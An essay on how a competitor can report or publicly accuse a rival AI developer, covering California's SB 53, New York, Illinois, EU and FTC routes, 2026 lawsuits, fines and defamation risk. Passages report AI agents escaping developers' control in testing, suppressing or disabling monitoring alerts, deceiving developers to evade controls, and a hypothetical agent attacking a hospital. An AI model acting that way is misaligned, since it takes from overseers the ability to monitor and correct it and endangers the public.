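The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take incident reports from "a frontier developer or a member of the public", so a competitor can report a rival whether or not it is a frontier developer itself. The competitor must give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, describe it briefly, and say whether the rival was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to attach proof.

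Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but may ignore reports from the public. Read literally, this requires officials to review one frontier developer's report about another. Legislators probably had in mind developers reporting on themselves, but a competitor still has reason to identify itself as a frontier developer when it files.

The definition of a critical safety incident is a bigger obstacle. It covers only four kinds of event:

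- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means, roughly, that a model's help with a weapon, its unsupervised crimes or its escape from control contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

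This explains how state officials could decide that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. A competitor could report an attack on a hospital by Northgate's N-2 agent if a patient came to harm, but probably not if the attack only disrupted appointments.

Northgate's failure to monitor N-2 is a breach of a safety framework, not an incident. SB 53 also punishes such breaches, but it provides no form for outsiders to report them. The competitor would have to write to the attorney general, the only person who can sue for the penalty.

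Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES invites the public to submit them confidentially on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Journalists can't get a report through a records request, but Northgate might still see it. Officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and if the state sues, Northgate's lawyers can ask for the evidence against it. A competitor's letter to the attorney general isn't listed in the exemption, so whether it could be disclosed would depend on the general rules for investigation files.

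SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand records or inspect a developer. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older laws, and served one on OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but requires it to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it.

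The $1 million cap applies to four offences: failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers must also report incidents.

The law gives more help to employees who report than to competitors. Under SB 53, staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without being punished by the frontier developer they work for. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they must report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to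 journalists, rival companies or, oddly, Cal OES, though an older provision of California's Labor Code protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency.

If a company retaliates, the employee can sue and need only show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

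A competitor that hears about Northgate's monitoring from someone who still works there should therefore encourage that person to contact the attorney general. The report would come from someone with direct knowledge and legal protection, and the competitor would avoid handling Northgate's secrets.

California has since added rules for auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any developer to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the laws too much credit when it describes them as a way to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

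### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, then agreed with the bill's sponsor to replace much of it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the deal cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A developer that fails to file a required disclosure also owes $1,000 a day.

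A competitor can expect to supply much the same information in New York as in California, and to get similar confidentiality. It should check again once New York's law is in force, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that this office will oversee developers and the attorney general will enforce the law.

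Employees in New York seem to get no special protection from the state's new AI law. The contents list of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has ten sections, none of them on whistleblowers. Employees would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct to a public body.

Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident and its four-part report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report their own incidents to the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Members of the public may also submit reports. The agency must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests.

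The main difference is a compulsory annual audit, starting in 2028. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor, give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The auditor must describe any material failure to comply, including failures to follow the developer's own framework. A competitor could then cite the auditor's finding instead of guessing. But the developer pays the auditor, and even state officials who request the report get a redacted copy unless they have other powers to demand the rest.

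Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the fines. Private parties, which would include competitors, have no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The state also amended its general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith. The duty to have and follow a framework doesn't start until 2028, so an Illinois complaint that Northgate broke its framework in 2027 would probably fail.

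### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on top of a model, complain to the office about the model's developer. The complaint must give the developer's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned, and the reasons for thinking the developer broke them. Unlike California's incident form, this kind of complaint would suit the Northgate charge well, provided that the missing monitoring also broke a duty in the Act.

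Whether a rival developer can use Article 89 depends on how the AI Office reads the definition of "downstream provider". The definition covers a company that integrates a model into a system, even if the model is its own. Read literally, it includes a competitor that runs a chatbot on its own model, even if that competitor has never used N-2. However, the drafters were presumably thinking of Northgate's business customers, so the AI Office might reject the competitor's complaint.

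A competitor could then try the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Competitors can't file an alert themselves, but nothing stops them from sending evidence to the panel. The experts must be independent of AI companies, so their alert would carry more weight than a rival's complaint.

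Once it has a case, the AI Office can do much more than Cal OES. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask for access to source code. Refusing, or giving misleading answers, can bring the same maximum fine as breaking the underlying rule. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the accused has a right to respond before a decision. A competitor should therefore assume that Northgate will learn what the complaint contains and perhaps guess who sent it.

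The Commission opened an anonymous whistleblower channel for the AI Act in November 2025. EU whistleblower law covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including former staff, contractors and job applicants. That is much broader than SB 53's protection for risk staff. An employer that penalizes someone after they report a breach has to prove that it had another reason. The law also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time. It protects only individuals, so it does not cover a rival company that reports a breach.

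### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Any person or company can ask it to investigate by sending a signed statement that explains the complaint. Its policy is to keep the complainant's name private unless the law requires otherwise, and the complainant doesn't become a party to the case.

An FTC charge has to concern consumers. If Northgate falsely told customers that it monitors every internal model, that could be deceptive. Recklessness without a false statement is harder to charge, because the FTC would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit outweighed it.

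The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead it issues an order, and the company can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The FTC Act has no general protection for employees who speak up, but SB 53 gives Californian risk staff some protection by including federal authorities among the people they may tell.

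In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Anthropic or OpenAI could now send evidence about the other to investigators who are already examining both. But because the sender is also under investigation, it may prefer not to raise the subject of monitoring failures.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida's suit, like California's against OpenAI, rests on older consumer and nuisance laws rather than the new AI statutes. The claims in all the 2026 suits are still allegations.

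California claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot". The state seems to have built much of its case on OpenAI's own disclosures:

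- The 80 incidents that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites are cases in which OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing. As IBTimes UK points out, they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.
- In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
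- Bonta noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reported. He can use this to argue that the company saw the danger coming.

OpenAI complains that it has been singled out. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that stray from their instructions. It doesn't dispute that the incidents happened, having reported them itself. The argument will probably be about whether its precautions were reasonable and whether its public promises were misleading.

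The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with each misleading communication counted as a separate violation. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the claim that it misled the public could lead to far larger penalties than the claim about escaped agents.

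In June, Florida filed a ten-count complaint against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state's evidence includes harm to individual people. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* mentions the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

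By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to the Associated Press, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. These cases are about how a released product behaves with its users. A competitor could test for some of that behaviour but would not have the victims' conversations.

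In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out would not apply, because the suit names four other companies. The plaintiffs argue that the companies can't reliably control their models and must stop causing harm. They cite press reports of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

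The companies' warnings show that their leaders knew of a general danger, but the warnings are weaker evidence that any particular practice broke the law. A court might also hesitate to punish executives for speaking frankly about risk, since they would then probably stop doing so.

None of the evidence described in these cases came from one developer informing on another. California relied on admissions, Florida on victims, and the nonprofits on the public record. A confidential tip could have prompted a subpoena without outsiders knowing, but the cases don't seem to have required a tip.

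Relying on admissions can discourage developers from making them. OpenAI's account of 80 incidents became a prominent part of the case against it, and other developers have probably noticed. Under SB 53, a company that hides a reportable incident risks a penalty of at most $1 million, while disclosing it could provide evidence for a lawsuit that seeks the company's profits. European cartel officials dealt with a similar problem by sparing Daimler a penalty because it had revealed the carmakers' collusion. An AI regulator could promise lower penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and reserve the highest for those it hides.

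A rival could also go to court itself. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) interprets SB 53 as barring private suits for noncompliance, except by whistleblowers. But California's Unfair Competition Law lets a business sue if it lost money or property because of an unfair practice, and the federal Lanham Act lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. The rival would have to show that Northgate's false safety claims cost it sales, which may be harder to prove than the missing monitoring. A court might also decide that a safety framework isn't advertising.

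### Whether the fines deter anything

Suppose a company cares only about money. It gains G by breaking a rule, has a probability p of getting caught, and then pays a fine F but keeps the gain. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if:

G < p × F

The table assumes a 25% chance of getting caught, which is a guess, and a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion.

| Highest fine | Where it applies | Largest gain it deters |
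|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; first violation in New York and Illinois | $250,000 |
| $3 million | Later violations in New York and Illinois | $750,000 |
| $1.5 billion | EU, at 3% of turnover | $375 million |

A company of this size takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Suppose skipping a promised test lets it launch a model a week early, raising that week's revenue by 10%, or about $96 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to get caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of getting caught were above 6.4%. New York's original $30 million maximum wouldn't have deterred it either, so the governor's cuts mattered less than they seem to.

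The state fines may be larger than those in the table, because SB 53 caps fines per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. If each day without monitoring were a separate violation, 100 days could cost Northgate $100 million, and a 25% chance of that fine would deter gains of up to $25 million. A developer that broke its framework, denied doing so and then failed to report a resulting incident would have committed at least three violations, however they are counted.

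The European figure is probably too high. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it may fine a company far less than the maximum. If the usual fine were a tenth of the cap, the largest gain it would deter would fall to $37.5 million, too little to stop the early launch.

By the same calculation, a competitor's report deters more when the maximum penalty is higher. If reports from rivals raised the chance of getting caught from 25% to 50%, they would add $250,000 to a cheat's expected costs under a $1 million cap, which a frontier developer would barely notice. Under the EU's cap, they would add $375 million. If deterrence were the only aim, a competitor with one good piece of evidence and a choice of where to report it should take it to the EU.

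I would not expect a fine capped at $1 million to have much effect by itself, but Northgate could also lose staff, customers and government contracts after a public ruling that it broke its own framework. Many of its employees presumably want to follow the rules anyway.

Courts can also take away the gain. California is asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, a remedy lawyers call disgorgement. If a company that gets caught loses its gain and pays the fine, breaking the rule doesn't pay when:

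G < p × F / (1 − p)

If the chance of being caught is 25%, requiring the company to give up its profit (disgorgement) as well as pay the fine raises the largest gain the penalty would deter from $250,000 to about $333,000 under the $1 million cap, and from $375 million to $500 million under the EU's cap. Disgorgement without a fine deters nothing in this model, because the company keeps its profit three times out of four and otherwise ends up where it started.

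### Orders to stop or change

A regulator's order can cost a developer more than a fine. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a model earned a fifth of a developer's $50 billion annual turnover, six weeks off the market would cost about $1.15 billion in sales, not counting later sales lost because customers switched permanently to a rival.

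SB 53 does not authorize anyone to halt training or withdraw a model. California is suing for court orders instead. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that these would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. For a competitor worried about safety, such an order is more useful than the penalties, since it would fix the problem the state complains about. But obtaining one may take years, and a judge would have to decide what counts as a secure environment for models that keep changing.

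Illinois has a narrower rule. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The rule can be used against a company that refuses to register, but not against one that registers and then behaves carelessly.

The FTC's orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. In several privacy cases, the agency has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. Having to delete a frontier model would be a far heavier penalty than any fine in the state laws. But the FTC would need to connect the deletion to the violation, and a monitoring failure is a less obvious reason to delete a model than improperly obtained training data.

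California may go further. Mondaq reports that an executive order Newsom signed on 18 September contemplates placing government-approved verifiers inside frontier developers and advancing a government-verified "kill switch". Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Stronger orders would make rivals more tempted to file reports for the wrong reasons, because Northgate's competitors would gain a great deal from six weeks without N-2. A regulator can open an inquiry on a plausible report, but its own staff should gather much stronger proof before it takes a model off the market.

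## Accusing in public

A competitor that has written to Northgate and then reported it to California's attorney general may hear nothing for months. Investigators rarely tell outsiders what they are doing, so the competitor may not know whether its report is being carefully investigated or hasn't been read. Meanwhile, N-2 may still be running without live monitoring, and the competitor can either keep waiting or publish its accusation.

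### When publishing is defensible

Publishing is easiest to defend when the private and official routes have failed or can't work in time. A slow regulator hasn't necessarily failed, so the accuser should decide in advance how long to wait, and wait less if people are being harmed. Under the invented figures used earlier, an accuser whose report has produced nothing needs 71% confidence to go public. The engineer's post and the hospital's logs brought the competitor's confidence to 82%, and a bare denial from Northgate would raise it to about 87%, so the competitor could publish.

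Whether to accuse in public also depends on whether outsiders can act on the warning. Hospitals can block N-2's agents, and customers can ask Northgate for proof that it has restored monitoring. If only a handful of organisations can act, the accuser should tell them directly instead of going to the press.

A public denial is another reason to accuse a rival in public. If Northgate tells journalists that it monitored N-2 throughout June, and a competitor has good evidence that it didn't, the competitor's silence leaves the public with a false account. Publishing also does less extra harm by then, because the subject is already in the news. An accuser that leaked the charge to provoke the denial can't use this justification.

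### The case against publishing

A warning is more likely to cause overreaction than panic. A hospital might switch off a safe and useful system because Northgate made it, or legislators might write a rule around one badly reported case. Officials often worry about panic, but sociologists have found that people rarely panic even in disasters, so this fear is probably exaggerated.

Retaliation is a more serious risk, and it may harm people other than the accuser. Northgate can sue the competitor or accuse it in return, but it can also look for the staff who talked. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. No court has yet tested his claim. But if a company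 did treat an internal critic that way, it would probably be at least as harsh with someone who had helped a rival.

Publishing can also help attackers. If an accuser reports that nobody monitors N-2 in real time, attackers learn which model to hijack. The accuser can leave a jailbreak prompt out of its statement, but any accusation that a safeguard is missing also alerts attackers to the gap. If the danger comes mainly from attackers and Northgate is close to a fix, it is usually better to wait a few weeks before publishing.

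### The criticism of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. In the same week, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out the missing card on his blog, and researchers at two of xAI's competitors soon complained about it on X.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called the Grok episode "completely irresponsible". According to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, he wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of documentation "reckless". Both men posted on their own accounts, so strictly speaking the accusations were theirs and not their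 employers'.

xAI's critics could prove that it had published no system card, since anyone could look for one. They could also cite xAI's agreement at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments, which Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Anyone with an account could question Grok to test Barak's claim that it gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.

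Barak and Marks could not prove that xAI had skipped its safety tests. Barak wrote only that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Marks wrote that Google and OpenAI at least do something to assess safety before release and document what they find, but "xAI does not." That could mean that xAI ran no tests, or that it ran some and published nothing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it was false that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. But he gave no results, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about a system card.

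xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It reports that the model scored 60 to 71% on a test of practical virology, where human experts score about 22%, and that xAI had put filters on requests related to biological weapons. Marks had wondered whether the results would call for additional safeguards, and by xAI's own account they did. The card describes the versions available to customers in August, so it doesn't establish whether xAI ran these tests before the launch. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, states that xAI tested Grok 4 Fast before release.

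The researchers' posts may have hastened the card, but xAI had other reasons to publish one. A congressional task force had asked about its pre-release testing and wanted answers by 11 August (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). EU obligations for developers of general-purpose models also took effect that month. The company, now called SpaceXAI, went on to issue a framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and publish a card for Grok 4.6 in 2026.

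xAI seems to have taken longer to improve Grok 4's safeguards than to publish its model card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that the model would still explain how to make sarin, a nerve gas, about a week after the card came out. According to the card, the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests. The model later stopped answering the sarin question. Critics who demand a missing document may get only the document, so it would have been better to ask for the safeguards as well.

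Critics could also say that Barak and Marks's own side was no better. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the cards for them. This was awkward for Barak but not for Marks, who worked for neither company. Marks had raised the point himself, writing that OpenAI and Google "have issues" but had at least done some testing. The distinction between a late card and no card was fair in July, but it no longer applied by the end of August, when xAI had published its card too.

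The posts were still defensible. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties applied yet, so Barak and Marks had no obvious regulator to tell. Their main fact was already public, so a false alarm about it was nearly impossible. Their guesses about what xAI did in private were less well supported. Insiders have since made stronger claims. The Decoder reports that one former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Like Kim's lawsuit, that is one side's account, and neither researcher could have cited it in 2025.

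Microsoft made a similar criticism in much drier terms. On its catalogue page, *Grok 4*, it tells customers that the model was "less aligned" than others it had tested and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft doesn't speculate about how xAI works. The warning is also easier to believe because Microsoft was selling the model.

### Musk and Altman on deaths

On 20 January 2026, Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." According to NDTV, he was sharing a post that blamed the chatbot for nine deaths since 2022, five of them suicides. Asianet Newsable reported that the post came from an influencer who mostly covers cryptocurrency. Pulse's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT,’ Elon Tells Users* noted that no independent investigation had verified the claims.

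Altman called the cases "tragic and complicated" and said that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of them in a fragile mental state. He then turned to the driver-assistance system made by Tesla, which Musk also runs: "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot." Newsmax reports that he also said Musk shouldn't be talking about guardrails, given Grok's record.

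Neither the nine reported deaths nor the billion users can show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more likely. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so a billion people would have around 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. The nine deaths are only the cases that someone noticed and connected to the chatbot, so the low count doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe. The conversations themselves would be better evidence, and families suing OpenAI had already submitted some of them in court.

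Altman's figure has the same defect. Whether fifty deaths is a lot depends on how far people drove with Autopilot on and how many would have died driving the same roads without it. Even if Autopilot is dangerous, that has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is safe. A reader who believed both men would conclude that both products kill people, but would not know how often or why.

Neither man withdrew anything as a result, and they were still trading insults in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk called Altman "Scam Altman" over a dispute about Apple's trade secrets, and that Altman replied by mocking Musk's plans for data centres in space.

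### What a public statement should contain

A public statement needs the six elements of a usable charge. Separating fact from inference is especially important in public, because the accused can use one overstatement to dismiss the rest. In November 2026 Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang were criticising Anthropic for being too willing to let AI take over human decisions. Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Nine months earlier he had said that in some safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A critic who quoted that remark and then argued about its meaning would have been much harder to dismiss.

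Because strangers will read the statement without having seen the earlier letters, it should also include the following.

- Confidence. A rough percentage is better than "we believe", which can mean almost anything.
- Method. Give the number of trials and how the accuser graded them, so that others can repeat the test.
- The accuser's own record on the same point. Readers will look it up anyway.
- The reply received, or the fact that none came. When AI Lab Watch republished its criticism of xAI's framework, it said that xAI hadn't replied and that it had heard no disagreement.
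- What the accuser withheld, and why. Otherwise readers may suspect that the missing part was inconvenient.
- A promise to correct mistakes openly. xAI's card for Grok 4 first credited outside testing to UK AISI. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI removed the name within about two days, announced nothing and left the date on the card unchanged. Readers had no way to tell whether the original had been wrong.

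For Northgate, the added parts might read:

> We think there is about an 85% chance that Northgate was not monitoring N-2 live in June. A former Northgate engineer has said so publicly. A hospital's logs show an N-2 agent attacking its network for two days, and we think live monitoring would have stopped the attack sooner. Northgate denies the charge but has not let an independent expert see its monitoring log. Our own live monitoring failed for nine days in March, and we published a report on the failure in April. We are withholding the hospital's name and the agent's method until the hospital has repaired its systems. If we are wrong, we will say so here and tell every journalist who received this statement.

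A communications department would most like to cut the sentence about March, but that sentence is the most likely to persuade a sceptical reader that the accuser cares about monitoring and not only about Northgate.

### When the accuser is liable in the United States

The law usually protects honest complaints to officials, but it gives a blog post much less protection. In an American defamation case, Northgate would have to show that the accuser made a false statement of fact about it to other people, was at fault, and damaged its reputation. Compare two sentences:

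1. "Northgate is reckless about safety."
2. "Northgate switched off N-2's monitoring in June and told its customers that it was still on."

Northgate may be able to sue over a false factual accusation, such as a claim that it faked its logs, because a court can examine the logs and the messages to customers. A judgement that nobody can prove true or false is usually safe from a lawsuit. However, the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a statement that implies false facts, so "I think Northgate faked its logs" is still a factual charge.

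In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety declared in a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported. A court would probably treat this campaign slogan as opinion, which makes it legally safer than a factual accusation. The centre also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, a claim that evidence could disprove. Accusing a company of lying is riskier than calling it wrong, because it implies that the company knew the truth. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in September Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, made that accusation against both companies.

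Musk's post about ChatGPT would have been hard to sue over, because his own words were advice and the claim about nine deaths was someone else's. American law generally doesn't hold people liable for reposting what others wrote online. A newspaper that printed the same claim would not have that protection.

A developer that sues for defamation may have to prove more than a false statement of fact. Public figures must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and a frontier developer in a public argument about its safety would probably count as a public figure. Actual malice means that the accuser knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, and despite the name, it has little to do with spite.

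*Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) shows how an accuser can fail this test. An Ohio newspaper reported that a candidate for judge had used "dirty tricks", without interviewing the witness best placed to confirm the story or listening to a tape the candidate had supplied. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper. It said that neither a failure to investigate nor a wish to beat a competitor proves malice by itself, but that deliberately avoiding the truth does. A developer that refused to look at Northgate's log because it might contradict the accusation would be in much the same position as the newspaper.

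These rules conflict with the advice to make accusations specific, because a vague insult is legally safer than a charge Northgate could check. An accuser can reduce the conflict by setting out its evidence and its doubts. If it estimates in an internal memo that the charge is 85% likely to be true but presents it as certain in a press release, Northgate's lawyers will quote the memo. The press release is harder to attack if it includes the 85% estimate.

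### False advertising

Competitors also face a legal risk that campaign groups mostly avoid. Northgate can sue a rival under the Lanham Act for false statements about Northgate's products in advertising or promotion. A rival could also use the Act to sue Northgate over false safety claims. Northgate would need to show that the rival's statement was likely to mislead customers and harm Northgate's business, but not that the rival knew it was false. A court can award up to three times the damages.

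Advertisements that cite tests are especially vulnerable to lawsuits, because in many courts the plaintiff can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim. Suppose a developer's sales team says "tests show that Northgate's model is three times as dangerous as ours" because Northgate's model gave 3 harmful answers in 20 and the developer's gave 1 in 20. Those results don't support the claim, so it could be false advertising even if Northgate's model is more dangerous.

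A safety finding about a rival carries less legal risk in a research paper than in advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a dispute between two makers of a drug for premature babies, a federal appeals court ruled that conclusions in a scientific article about an unsettled question could not support a false-advertising claim. A developer should therefore let its researchers publish such findings, methods included, and keep them out of its sales material. California law similarly lets defendants get weak lawsuits over public debate thrown out early, but not when a company is sued for what it told customers about a competitor.

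### Britain and the European Union

English law is easier on accusers in that a company can't sue for defamation unless the statement has caused it serious financial loss, or is likely to. But if the company meets that test, the law is harder on the accuser, who has to prove that the charge is true, while the company doesn't have to prove actual malice. A competitor that is 87% sure about Northgate could lose in London if the engineer refuses to testify, unless it shows that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Having asked Northgate for its side would help it show this. English law also protects honest opinion if the statement indicates what the opinion is based on.

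The EU has no single defamation law, so the rules vary by country, and several countries are stricter with competitors than with other critics. In Germany, a company that publishes damaging facts about a competitor generally has to be able to prove them. In France, even a true statement can count as unlawful disparagement of a competitor's product, unless it concerns a matter of general interest, has a sufficient factual basis and is expressed with restraint. EU advertising rules also require comparisons with a competitor to be objective and verifiable by customers.

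A statement on a website can reach all these countries at once. "Reckless" may be the safest word in an American court, but a French judge could hold it against the accuser. A developer with business in Europe should therefore leave the word out and publish the evidence.

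## Judging an accusation made by a competitor

The company that publicly accused Northgate sells a competing model, which is a reason to trust the company less. How much less depends on what it would have said if Northgate had done nothing wrong.

### What a company gains by accusing a rival

Developers compete for staff as well as customers. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly. A company with that history will hire more easily if people believe its competitors are careless.

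Investors matter even more now that developers are listing their shares. Anthropic's November listing and the private share sales alongside it raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. A safety scare that cut that valuation by 1% would have cost shareholders about $15 billion. OpenAI plans to list later and will want money from many of the same investors.

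An accusation can also lead to rules that burden rivals more than the accuser. A developer that already monitors its models live would lose little from a law requiring it, while Northgate would have to build a monitoring system.

A competitor's commercial motives don't make its accusation false. A company with good monitoring has the same motives to expose a rival whose monitoring really is bad.

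### What a company gains by staying silent

A developer with the same problem as its rival won't want to start an argument about it. It may also fear retaliation from the rival or from politicians. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety stance (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The company was already fighting the White House in court over limits on military use of its models (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

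Some developers also own part of a rival. Google builds frontier models, but it is also Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If Google published an alarming finding about Anthropic, it could lose money in all three roles.

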